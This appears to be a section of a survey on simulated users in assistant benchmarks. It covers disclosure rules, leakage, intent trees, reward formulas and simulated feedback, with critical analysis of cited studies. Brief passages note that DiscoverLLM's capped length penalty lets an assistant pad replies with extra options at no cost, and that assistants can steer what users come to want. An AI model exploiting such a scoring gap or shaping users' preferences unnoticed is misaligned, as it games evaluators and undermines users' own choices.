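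VagueBench scores the final answer by combining precision $P$, the share of requirements reflected in the answer that the user really has, with recall $R$, the share of the user's requirements that the answer covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If we count only the five hidden requirements, the answer reflects three, two of them correctly, so $P = 2/3$, $R = 2/5$ and $F_1 = 0.50$.

Now suppose a more generous rule lets the user answer a broad question with everything it covers. When the assistant asks about requirements, the user says they need a place near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a head, with a private room if possible. The assistant has all five requirements after the same two questions and can score 1.00.

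The table adds another assistant, which asks five narrow questions, one for each requirement:

| Assistant | Rule | Requirements learned | Questions | Learned per question | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad questions | Strict | 2 of 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Broad questions | Generous | 5 of 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Narrow questions | Strict | 5 of 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Narrow questions | Generous | 5 of 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

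The assistant that asks narrow questions scores twice as high under the strict rule. Under the generous rule, the two give equally good answers, and the one that asks broad questions takes less of the user's time. A tester could therefore recommend either assistant, depending on the rule.

The strict rule also favours assistants that happen to ask about the categories in the tester's table. The fifth rule lets an assistant ask all its questions in one long message and get every answer at once, though a real user might find such a message tiresome.

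### Hints, fallbacks and late preferences

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests travel planning with a simulated user who starts with a vague plan, reveals preferences a few at a time and often only hints at them. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a meeting soon after landing. Even the best models of 2025 uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by interacting with the user. On average, only 20% of the answers met all of the user's preferences.

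The travel half of *ACCORD* reuses *UserBench* tasks and adds new kinds of preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 88% of the ordinary hidden preferences there, but this figure can't be compared directly with *UserBench*'s 30%. *UserBench* counts preferences that the assistant uncovered, while *ACCORD* counts preferences that the final booking or purchase satisfies, and an assistant can satisfy a preference it never asked about. In the shopping half, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of the tasks it completed, yet its purchases satisfied 71% of the ordinary hidden preferences.

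*ACCORD* has four kinds of preference, each with its own disclosure rule. One of its sample users, who is looking for protein powder, has all four:

- **Underspecified.** The powder must be gluten-free. The user says so if the assistant asks about dietary needs, but doesn't list several preferences at once.
- **Flexible.** The user would like a powder without genetically modified ingredients but could live without this. They admit it only when the assistant reports difficulty finding one.
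- **Unachievable.** The user asks for strawberry, which the shop doesn't have. If the assistant reports this, they settle for vanilla. Until then, they don't mention vanilla.
- **Triggered.** The user wants a pack of 19 servings but says so only after the assistant has mentioned that size. If the assistant just asks what size they want, they deflect.

The triggered rule makes more sense for another of the benchmark's examples, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates until the assistant mentions a shoe that has them. Such preferences resemble those in DiscoverLLM, which form only when the user sees options. It is harder to imagine a shopper who can't answer a question about pack size but immediately recognises 19 servings.

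The scores below, from 0 to 1, show how well two of the five tested models satisfied each kind of preference in the tasks they completed:

| Preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
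| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The flexible preferences look easiest partly because missing one still earns partial credit, between 0.3 and 0.7 in the travel tasks. If the average credit was 0.5, Claude's score of 0.93 means it fully met about 86% of them, roughly the same share as for underspecified preferences. For unachievable preferences, the score depends on whether the assistant satisfies the fallback. The travel tasks include a decoy that meets every preference except the fallback, so an assistant that never learns about the fallback can easily book the decoy.

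*ACCORD* calls triggered preferences the hardest kind for all models in both domains, but in travel, three of the five models scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences. The low scores for triggered preferences in shopping are based on only about 35 preferences across 100 tasks.

No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of tasks. Prompting the models to decide at each step whether to consult the user barely helped the stronger ones. Llama 3.1 70B's completion rate in travel fell from 96% to 23% because the model asked so many questions that it used up its 20 dialogue turns before booking anything.

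### Disclosure that the assistant has to earn

Under the rules described so far, an assistant can learn most preferences by asking the right question. But people don't always answer questions about painful subjects, however precise the wording. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI companions, which people talk to for emotional support, with a simulated user who opens up or withdraws depending on how the companion behaves. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out and tests the rule that governs this simulated user.

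The simulated user has a list of things it might say. Each item has a depth (surface, mid or core) and a gate, which is the condition for saying it. Many items also have a guard, which is how the user avoids the subject while that condition is unmet, for example by joking or playing it down. Some items may stay unsaid even if the companion does everything right.

One user in *CompanionBench* says that she is getting married next year and is terrified. Liu, Chai and colleagues illustrate how she might react to three replies. If the companion says that her fear makes sense because marriage looks to her like giving up her own say, she explains that she is afraid of losing control of her life. If it offers general sympathy, she says only that the feeling has "just been sitting there for months." If it tells her affectionately that such fears are normal and that the two of them will be very happy,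 she answers only "mm." This third reply sounds the warmest, but she particularly dislikes being told that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it.

The full rule tracks a level from 0 to 4. Levels 0 and 1 allow surface material, levels 2 and 3 also allow mid-depth material, and level 4 allows everything. Each reply by the companion can change the level:

| Companion's reply | Effect on the level |
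|---|---|
| Accurately names what the user feels | Rises to 2 if lower |
| Keeps this up without judging or pushing an agenda | Rises to 3 if already at 2 |
| Stays steady after a painful disclosure | Rises to 4 if already at 3 |
| Maintains the existing warmth, or rushes to give advice | No change |
| Is generic | Falls to 1 if higher |
| Lectures, or does something this user particularly dislikes | Falls by 1 |

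Three good replies of the right kinds can therefore take the user from level 0 to level 2, then 3, then 4. A lecture at level 4 lowers the level to 3, and the companion must earn level 4 again. Oddly, a bland reply at level 4 lowers it further, to 1. Liu, He and colleagues chose this so that a companion couldn't keep the user's deepest trust with empty replies. A bland reply at level 0 or 1 doesn't lower the level, which they call a defect in the rule.

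When the researchers generated training conversations, a model classified each companion reply, and a program computed the level and gave the model playing the user an instruction on how deep it could go. During a test, the finished simulator gets no such instruction and has to reproduce the behaviour it learned. After the conversation, a judge labels the replies, and a program recomputes the levels to find where the user spoke too early or failed to withdraw.

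Liu, Chai and colleagues tested 28 companions in 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users in each of two languages. The companions' average depths ranged from 0.96 to 1.43, on a scale where 1 is mid-depth and 2 is core. Only about 2% of their replies earned the highest level of trust. Companions' rubric scores correlated strongly with how many of their replies earned trust (0.94), but only weakly with how much users disclosed (0.25). The correlation with disclosure may be weak partly because the companions differed so little in average depth. The 0.94 may be somewhat inflated, because the judge that labelled the replies also contributed to the rubric scores.

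### What changing the gate did to the rankings

Liu, He and colleagues measured how strongly a simulator's disclosure depends on the companion. They ran each simulator with the same users and two kinds of companion, one supportive and one instructed to do what the user dislikes. The score is the share of users who went beyond surface material only with the supportive companion, minus the share who did so only with the other one. In English, an untrained model scored 0.14, and trained simulators scored between 0.59 and 0.68.

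The behaviour came from the generated conversations in the training data. In Chinese, a simulator trained only on generated conversations scored 0.61, while one trained only on real conversations scored 0.08. Real users had rarely talked to a good companion, since raters judged the companion's side to be good in only 2.3% of the real conversations.

The researchers then tested whether details of the gate affect a ranking of 12 companions. They trained two versions of the simulator at each of two sizes. In one version, the training data included labels showing which gate and guard belonged to each item, and in the other it didn't. They also tried GPT-5.1 with a prompt in place of a trained simulator. The table compares each resulting ranking with that of the original *CompanionBench* simulator:

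| Simulated user | Rank correlation with the original | Change in the 12 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator, run again | 0.986 | not reported |
| 122 billion parameters, with labels | 0.993 | none detected |
| 122 billion parameters, without labels | 0.888 | none detected |
| 35 billion parameters, with labels | 0.853 | none detected |
| 35 billion parameters, without labels | 0.923 | not tested directly |
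| GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 0.972 | all higher, by 0.52 points |

At both sizes, removing the labels moved at least one companion three places in the ranking, compared with a shift of one place from rerunning the original simulator. Liu, He and colleagues conclude that the gate affects the ranking.

The evidence that the labels keep the ranking accurate is weaker than it looks. The smaller simulator agreed less with the original when it had the labels than when it didn't, the opposite of what one would expect if they helped. Rerunning the same simulator also doesn't show how much a ranking changes when a new simulator is trained on the same data. Without that comparison, the three-place difference could be ordinary variation between trained models.

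The simulators trained without labels still had a working gate. The larger one scored 0.60 for dependence on the companion, close to the 0.65 scored by the version trained with labels. The experiment therefore shows what happened when the researchers removed the labels from the training data. The effect of removing the gate is unknown, because they did not rank the companions with a simulated user who opens up to everyone.

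The GPT-5.1 result is easier to interpret. This simulated user disclosed core material much more often and gave every companion a higher score, but it hardly changed their ranking. The higher scores would still matter to anyone comparing a new companion's score with scores from an earlier simulator.

### Leakage and how testers prevent it

Leakage occurs when a hidden preference reaches the assistant in a way the disclosure rule doesn't allow. It makes the test easier, and unevenly so if the simulated user reveals more to some assistants than to others. Language models that simulate users are prone to leakage because they have the preferences in their prompt and generally try to be helpful.

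In the illustration from *CompanionBench*, for example, the bride reveals her fear of losing control of her life after a single good reply, even though her list classes it as core material, which requires the highest level of trust.

The surest defence is to withhold the preferences from the simulated user. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' (2026) *VitaBench 2.0*, the assistant has to infer preferences from records of the user's earlier orders, searches and conversations. *VitaBench 2.0* includes more than 2,000 preferences for 56 fictional users, such as wanting drinks with half the sugar and no ice. The simulated user has only a to-do list with the current request. If the assistant asks about preferences, the user gives vague answers such as "whatever" or "you decide".

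Some tasks require the assistant to ask a question, and the simulated user has a prepared answer. One user drinks strong coffee in the morning but tolerates only a little caffeine in the afternoon, and asks the assistant to order coffee for a meeting. The assistant has to ask when the meeting is, and the user then says it is in the afternoon. The models did much worse on tasks where they had to notice that information was missing and find it. The Claude models, for example, averaged 27.4 out of 100 on these tasks, compared with 46.0 on tasks where the records were enough.

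A simulated user that isn't given the preferences also can't object when the assistant ignores them. It accepts any recommendation that meets the explicit conditions of the request, so it would accept a fruit tea with full sugar, and only the evaluator would mark the order as wrong. This works for testing memory, but it wouldn't work for the essay, where the assistant has no earlier records and learns the user's taste mainly from their objections.

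*ACCORD*'s simulated user has access to the preferences, so a second model call checks each message before the assistant sees it. The checker reads the user's instructions and the conversation, and looks for problems such as revealing a triggered preference too early. If it finds a problem, it explains it and the simulated user writes a new message, up to five times.

*ACCORD* also includes eight tests of whether the user's messages follow the rules, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The results for GPT-5.1, which played the user in the main experiments, included these:

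| What the simulated user should do | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a triggered preference back until the assistant mentions it | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| Reveal it once the assistant has mentioned it | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| Keep a fallback back until the first choice proves unavailable | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| Pass every applicable test in a message | 94.4% | 83.0% |

These errors bias the scores in opposite directions. If the simulated user reveals a fallback too early, an unachievable preference becomes easier to satisfy. Failing to mention a triggered preference makes that preference harder to satisfy, which may explain some of the low scores for triggered preferences. Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If each travel message has an 83% chance of passing and errors are independent, only 47% of conversations with four user messages will be free of errors.

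In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether an assistant can learn over 99 sessions how a person wants it to behave, such as whether to ask before sending a message. The simulated user knows these preferences, but the assistant sees only the user's messages. The user sees what the assistant does, though not which setting it has chosen, and keeps notes between sessions, for instance that the assistant "tends to over-explain". Prompt rules, a program and a judge block any message that names or otherwise reveals a setting.

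An audit of all the reported runs found no leakage. Annotators also checked a sample of the user's reactions and found that 99.3% conveyed the preference, as they were meant to. Conveying a preference can be hard to distinguish from leaking it. For example, a user who says that the assistant could have just sent the message makes the preference fairly obvious without naming a setting. An audit therefore needs a precise definition of what the user may say.

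A user's identity can also reveal their preferences. Li and colleagues based their four users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, whose habits may appear in a language model's training data. Given a character's real identity, a model predicted 53.2% of the settings correctly. With names, workplaces and places changed, it predicted 46.4% correctly, close to chance (45.2%).

### Do people talk like this?

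Simulated users tend to give information earlier than people do unless a strict rule holds them back, but such a rule can also make them less realistic. Someone with a budget and a private room in mind would probably mention at least one of them when asked about requirements for a meal, but VagueBench's user mentions neither. In other ways this user is easier to deal with than real people, because it gives a clear answer to every question that matches, while they answer partially, change the subject or refuse to elaborate. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on what an assistant could achieve with real users.

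Liu, He and colleagues checked their gate against 999 real Chinese-language conversations between people and AI companions. People tended to disclose deep material after the companion behaved in ways that open the gate, but this behaviour didn't reliably predict how deep they eventually went. The apparent relationship shrank from 0.49 to 0.15 and lost statistical significance when separate judge calls labelled the companion's replies and the user's disclosures.

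The simulated user also appears more reserved than real people. It reached core material in 20% of conversations, compared with 31% and 37% in two groups of real users, though the researchers had chosen real users with deep material to disclose. They note that people may open up to an AI more readily than the gate allows. It is also unclear which items count as core. When five raters sorted items by depth, their majority label matched the original for only 35% of the core items, about what random guessing among three labels would give.

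In a blind test, five raters from the project team saw a real conversation and two possible next messages, one from the real user and one from a gated simulator. They mistook the simulator's message for the real one 38% of the time, so they could often tell the two apart. Comparing whole conversations, they rated the gated simulator more lifelike than GPT-5.3 in 68% of judgements.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *ACCORD* compared their disclosure rules with people's answers to the same questions. Testers could do this fairly easily by giving people the Palo Alto scenario, asking whether they have any requirements for the meal, and counting how many mention the budget. If most do, the strict rule underrates assistants that ask broad questions.

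## Preferences that form only when the user sees options

The diner in Palo Alto has a budget in mind from the start, and a disclosure rule only determines when the diner reveals it. But someone who asks for a personal essay may not know what tone they want until they read a draft in the wrong one. Asking about tone before then doesn't help, because they don't have an answer yet.

*DimSteer* (2026), a tool that shows writers how a text could vary, relies on this difference. A writer may not think to ask for a less deferential message but may realise they want one once they see the option.

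### When a question is not enough

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. For each feature, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People who asked for examples then stated a preference 85% of the time, and those who asked for an explanation did so 75% of the time. The researchers accepted any written preference, so some people may have made one up to finish the task. The study also had no comparison group that answered the same question twice without help.

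Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping benchmark around this idea. GPT-5.2 led the simulated user to the right product in 57.0% of cases when questions could bring out all of the user's preferences, and in 27.7% when some needed examples or explanations.

The way the benchmark sorts preferences probably exaggerates the drop. A program uses purchase records to infer which features a user can't judge without an explanation, and it counts features that are rare in the catalogue among them. As a result, none of the simulated book buyers can name an author they want until the assistant has explained something about authors.

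### The intent tree

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated user whose preferences become more specific during the conversation, and uses it to train assistants. The paper calls these preferences intents and arranges them in trees, with broad ones at the top and specific ones below. In an example about the tone of a personal essay, the top intent is a unique tone, the next is a personal but composed tone, and the last is a personally revealing but emotionally restrained tone.

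The trees come from finished works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the specific requirements that a story or drawing meets, then loosens them step by step, for example from a tabby cat to a cat to a pet. It arranges the resulting intents in trees, each covering one aspect of the work, such as subject or tone. The average work has about 27 intents in five or six trees. Claude then writes an opening request that mentions a few of the top intents, and the simulated user starts with only these.

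Crowdworkers checked 314 pairs of neighbouring intents. In 85.7% of the pairs, both intents concerned the same aspect of the work, and in 85.1% of those, the lower intent was meaningfully more specific. About 73% passed both tests. In one faulty pair, the user must discover that the article should include additional information before discovering that it should end with a recent news item. Kim and colleagues argue that such faults affect all assistants equally.

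### Three states and the rule for moving between them

Each intent is in one of three states, which limit what the simulated user can say about it:

| State | What the user can say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered | Which aspect feels wrong, but not how to change it | "Not sure about the tone" |
| Emerging | A vague hint at the direction | "Maybe something a bit quieter?" |
| Discovered | The intent itself | "I want it emotionally restrained" |

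If the latest draft misses several intents, the simulated user talks only about the discovered ones. If the draft meets every discovered intent, the user hints at emerging ones. It expresses vague dissatisfaction when it has nothing clearer to say.

Let $I_t$ be the set of discovered intents at turn $t$. An intent can be discovered next if the one above it already has been:

$$\mathcal{R}(I_t) = \{v : \text{parent}(v) \in I_t,\ v \notin I_t\}$$

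The assistant's reply then adds every available intent that it engages:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{v \in \mathcal{R}(I_t) : \text{the reply engages } v\}$$

Gemini 3 Flash judges which intents each reply engages. A reply directly engages an intent if it contains a draft that satisfies the intent, or a question or suggestion that names it. The intent then counts as discovered immediately, and Gemini checks the intents below it, so a single draft can uncover a whole branch. If a reply offers several options, only one has to match. "Would you like it emotionally restrained?" qualifies as direct engagement, but "What tone would you like?" is too general.

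Tangential engagement means that the reply offers something of the same kind that doesn't match, such as a dog when the intent is a cat. A program gives each near miss 0.25 points and compares the reply's total with a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each intent. If the total is higher, the intent moves up one state and the threshold returns to its original value. Otherwise the program subtracts the total from the threshold, so the next near miss is more likely to move the intent up. Users can therefore discover an intent by seeing options that don't match it.

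Gemini checks one tree at a time, starting with the first that still has something left to discover. The assistant gets no credit for a perfect ending while the user is still working out the tone.

### Two assistants over three turns

Suppose the user who moved back in with their parents knows only that the essay should have a distinctive tone. Below this in the tree is an understated tone, and below that an understated tone with dry humour. The threshold for the understated tone is 0.6. One assistant asks general questions and the other shows short sample openings:

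| Turn | First assistant asks | Result | Second assistant shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What tone would you like? | No change | A sentimental opening and an angry one | Two near misses score 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.1 |
| 2 | Could you describe the tone? | No change | A slapstick opening | One near miss scores 0.25, and "understated" is now emerging |
| 3 | How should the reader feel? | No change | A solemn, restrained opening and a restrained one with dry jokes | Both hidden intents are discovered |

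After the first turn, both users can say only that the tone isn't right. The user who has seen three openings can ask for something quieter after the second turn and for dry humour after the third. The user who has answered three questions still can't say what is wrong.

The first assistant could have caught up by asking whether the user wanted an understated essay with dry humour. The simulator therefore rewards an assistant for offering specific possibilities, whether in a draft or a question.

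### The reward and the discovery score

In training, each reply earns one point per newly discovered intent, minus a penalty for length. For a reply of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the reward is

$$R = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min(\lambda \max(0,\, n-\tau),\, 1)$$

For most of the training, Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and $\tau$ to 250. If the second assistant's third reply were 750 tokens long, its reward would be $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. The penalty can't exceed 1, so a reply that uncovers anything never has a negative reward. The penalty stops growing at 1,250 tokens, so an assistant can add more options beyond that length, in case one matches, without lowering its reward.

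To compare finished conversations, Kim and colleagues use a normalised discovery score. It leaves out the intents that every assistant found, which were too easy, and those that none found. For one work,

$$\text{score} = \frac{|I_T| - |I_{\text{all}}|}{|I_{\text{any}}| - |I_{\text{all}}|}$$

where $I_T$ contains the intents this assistant found by the end, $I_{\text{all}}$ those that every assistant found and $I_{\text{any}}$ those that at least one found. An intent that is still emerging counts as half. If an assistant found 7 intents, every assistant found 3 of them, and 11 were found by at least one, the score is $(7-3)/(11-3) = 0.5$.

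This score depends on which assistants take part. If a new assistant finds four intents that no other assistant found, the count rises from 11 to 15 and the first assistant's score drops to $4/12 = 0.33$, although its conversations haven't changed.

Adding a new assistant can even reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose A finds two more intents than B for one work and two fewer for another, and the denominators are 8 and 10. A leads by 0.25 on the first work and trails by 0.20 on the second, so it wins overall. If the new assistant raises the first denominator to 12, A's lead there shrinks to 0.17 and B wins overall.

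The scores in *DiscoverLLM* shift between comparisons. The untrained Qwen3-8B scores 40.7% on technical writing in the main experiment but 34.1% in one with fewer models, though new simulated conversations may explain part of the difference. Discovery scores from different papers therefore can't be compared.

### What training on this user achieved

Kim and colleagues used three tasks: creative writing based on posts from a Reddit forum, technical writing based on news articles, and drawing in SVG, a format that describes images in code. To make training data, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 each answered the simulated user at every turn, and the simulator scored both answers. The researchers then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to prefer the higher-scoring answers. They also trained Qwen directly on the reward.

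They compared the trained models with the original ones, with the original ones given a prompt about helping users discover what they want, and with CollabLLM, which builds on the same Llama model. Each test used 100 works per task and three five-turn conversations per work. Gemini 3 Flash played the user, and GPT-5.1 judged the finished work. These are the discovery scores in percent, with the fully trained version of each model in the last column:

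| Model and task | Original | With prompt | CollabLLM | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 48.7 |

The prompt made Llama worse because Llama mostly responded by asking questions the simulated user couldn't answer. Qwen offered concrete options instead and improved or held steady. Kim and colleagues similarly attribute CollabLLM's low scores to its training, which had mainly taught it to ask clarifying questions. But the simulator's rules make this outcome almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence of how real people would respond to the same questions.

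Discovering more intents didn't always lead to a better result. In creative writing, the trained Llama had the highest discovery score of the Llama models, but its final stories met 28.4% of the most specific intents, compared with 30.0% for the original model.

The savings in length also depend on which model is used for comparison. In drawing, one trained version of Qwen used 40% fewer tokens than the original model and 17% fewer than the prompted model, which discovered just as much as the original with far fewer tokens.

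The trained Llama still led when the researchers replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, or changed some of the simulator's rules, with an average score 6% to 9% higher than the best baseline's in each case. All these versions used the same kind of tree, so stronger evidence comes from CollabLLM's own simulated user, who knows from the start what the document should say. The trained Llama produced the closest match to the intended document there too, so learning to show options had not made it worse with users who already know what they want.

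### The study with 75 people

Kim and colleagues also had 75 crowdworkers write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants: the original Qwen, the prompted Qwen or a trained version. Each person sent at least eight messages, then rated the conversation and the finished text from 1 to 10. People who used the trained assistant gave higher ratings on average and finished sooner. Some found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it deleted an idea they had only asked it to adjust.

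The differences are small. With the trained assistant, 84% of people rated the conversation 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, those are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25. The simulator had ranked the prompted assistant above the original in creative writing, but fewer people gave the prompted one a high rating. With so few people, this disagreement could be due to chance, but the study still doesn't show that the simulator ranks assistants as people would.

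The study also did not test whether people's wishes pass through the three states. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design more directly. Its simulated user learns facts instead of preferences, and fixed rules determine what it can understand after each reply. The paper compared the simulator with 705 conversations between people and assistants. Where people clearly favoured one assistant or teaching style over another, the simulator's results favoured the same one in 73% to 74% of cases, with 50% expected by chance. Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for intent trees.

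### Do the intents exist beforehand?

Before the assistant writes anything, the tree already contains everything the simulated user could want. The assistant's replies affect how much of it the user discovers and how quickly, but they can't change what is in it. Psychologists have long doubted that real preferences are fixed in advance like this.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often form their preferences when asked about them, so how they are asked affects the answer. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Players chose between two bets and then named the lowest price they would accept for each. The first bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The second had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

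Of the players who chose the first bet, 87% asked a higher price for the second. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets give more weight to the odds. There is no better reason to treat one answer as the real preference than the other. Similarly, a reader might choose a restrained essay over a sentimental one, yet score the sentimental one higher when rating each separately. A tree with a single fixed intent for tone couldn't represent that reader.

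Kim and colleagues cite Slovic in support of their rule for near misses, but Slovic's argument counts against the fixed tree. They acknowledge the problem and say they model users discovering their preferences, not constructing them. This is a reasonable simplification for many intents. For example, a student with a 600-word limit has that limit before seeing any draft. Slovic's claim is also mainly about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, and the casino effect disappeared in some market experiments with repetition, feedback and heavy penalties for inconsistency.

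Researchers could test which intents exist before users see any options. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that a genuine preference stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what people actually choose and fits with their related attitudes. Testers could show people the same essay openings in different orders. If the order changes which tone people end up wanting, they didn't have that preference before they saw the openings. The study with 75 people couldn't show this because each person had only one conversation.

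### Users who change their minds

The simulated user never gives up an intent once it has discovered it. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption against the 75 conversations and found a reversal in only four, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. This is probably an undercount, because a language model first flagged likely cases and people checked only those. The tasks also took only 15 minutes on average, which left little time for people to change their minds. Simon et al. (2008) give another reason to doubt the assumption, noting that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding.

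Assistants also have trouble when users change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned ordinary test problems into conversations in which the user adds details, corrects earlier ones and switches tasks. The last message always completes the original problem, so a program can still check the answer. With two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths problems and from 86% to 80% on software tasks. The figures don't separate corrections from the other changes, and the corrections were scripted rather than prompted by anything the assistant had shown the user.

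Kim and colleagues argue that letting the simulated user reverse a preference would only make their task harder, but it could also change which assistant does best. An assistant that keeps following every earlier preference would do well with their simulated user and badly with a writer who asks for free verse and later wants rhyme.

### Preferences that come from the assistant

Because the tree is fixed, the assistant can't give the simulated user a new preference. If a sentimental ending isn't in the tree, the user stays dissatisfied no matter how often the assistant suggests one.

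Real people may be easier to influence. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In four trials per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People didn't report 91% of these swaps, and some justified the choice with details from the answer they had rejected. They had little at stake, and a writer would probably notice a swap more readily in their own essay. People can also accept a swapped answer without wanting it, although Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping the face people had chosen for another influenced their later choices.

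*Reactive Writers* (2026) comes closer to the essay. It draws on interviews with 19 people who had written with an AI tool and on an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the tool's suggestions before they had finished thinking for themselves, then developed those ideas. They didn't notice this influence and felt fully in control. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should measure how AI systems shape what people come to want.

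DiscoverLLM's simulated user can't provide that measurement. An assistant that steers everyone towards the same sentimental ending would get a low discovery score because the ending matches few trees, but real users might adopt the ending and rate the assistant highly. In the study with 75 people, one participant said that the trained assistant had "anticipated what I was thinking." The assistant may have found a wish the participant already had, or it may have given them the idea. Neither the comment nor the satisfaction rating shows which happened.

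## How a simulated user judges a response and gives feedback

People often keep part of their opinion of an answer to themselves. Suppose the user who wants a personal essay gets a second draft that is short and dry enough but still ends with a lesson. They might complain about the ending, say "thanks, that works" and delete the last paragraph themselves, or move on and ask for a title. The user could have the same opinion of the draft in all three cases, but the assistant sees only the message.

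A tester can record both a simulated user's private verdict on a response and its spoken feedback to the assistant. In each turn, the simulated user compares the response with its needs and reaches a verdict, such as a score or a decision about whether a draft is usable. It then writes a message that complains, accepts the response or moves on. A program stores the verdict and passes only the message to the assistant. The tester gets an opinion on every response, which real users rarely provide, but the value of that opinion depends on how the simulated user forms it.

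### Asking whether the result is usable

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compares how 18 assistants go about everyday tasks, for example whether they ask questions before answering. Its simulated user, GPT-5.6 Sol, has one prompt for answering the assistant's questions and another for reacting to finished work. The second prompt contains the user's needs, the reason for each, the conversation and the previous version of the work. The simulated user has to decide whether it could use the work as it stands, judging it against those reasons rather than a checklist. It can therefore accept an imperfect draft or reject a polished one, depending on whether the draft serves its purpose.

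There are three possible verdicts:

| Private verdict | When it applies | What the user says |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The work is usable, even if imperfect | A brief acceptance |
| MORE | The work isn't usable yet | A complaint about the one thing that bothers them most |
| GIVEUP | The new version is no better, or asking again seems pointless | That they are dropping the request |

The model writes the verdict first, then the needs behind it, then the message. A complaint must react to the draft, not recite a requirement. For example, the essay user could say that the ending made them cringe, but not that the essay must end without a lesson. The user can raise a need they have never mentioned, but can't pretend to have mentioned it before or tell the assistant to ask them something. Some facts are guarded, meaning the user reveals them only in answer to a specific question. A complaint can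 describe the problem that a guarded fact causes, but can't state the fact.

The user can ask for changes at most twice. Song and colleagues set this limit to keep transcripts short enough for a judge to label reliably. However, the limit and the rule of one complaint at a time restrict what the assistant can find out. Suppose the first draft of an essay is too long and too warm, and it ends with a lesson. The user complains about the length and then about the tone. If the assistant fixes only those two problems, the third draft still has the lesson, and the user must accept it or give up. An assistant that asks about the ending earlier has an advantage.

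The simulated users' feedback habits come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Some users name the problem, while others only say that something is wrong or rephrase their request. Song and colleagues set each user's tolerance for imperfection directly, so it is an assumption.

Three outside annotators rated 74 of the simulated user's messages for naturalness, fit with the context and consistency, and the average ratings were between 4.55 and 4.68 out of 5. The annotators saw the conversation but not the user's hidden needs, so they could have given a high rating to a natural-sounding complaint about the wrong thing. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the messages were well worded than that the user's verdicts on the assistant were correct. A wrong verdict does limited harm in this benchmark because it only steers the conversation,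 and a separate judge labels the assistant's behaviour. It would do more harm if it were used as a score.

### Leaving the score to a separate module

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can learn from feedback on earlier tasks. In most of its tasks, the simulated user, usually Qwen3-32B, writes down its reasoning, decides whether to continue, and writes its next message. A separate module, the SatisfactionScorer, then rates the assistant's last response from 1 to 10. The scorer's prompt describes it as an expert evaluator and includes the conversation and the reference answer or criteria, but not the simulated user's reasoning.

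For questions with a correct answer, a program sets the score without using a model. In one dataset, a correct answer gets a 9 and an incorrect one gets a 3. In another, the score depends on how closely the response's words match those of the correct answer.

The satisfaction rating in *MemoryBench* is therefore closer to a judge's score than to a user's opinion. It can also contradict the spoken feedback, because the simulated user can thank the assistant for a response that the scorer rates 4. But because the scorer is a separate module, testers can check or replace it without changing the simulated user.

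The simulated user sees the reference answer too. In one task, it asks for a popular article about a scientific paper, and its prompt contains the title and abstract of a published popular article. Real users have no reference answer to compare the response with, so their complaints are probably less precise.

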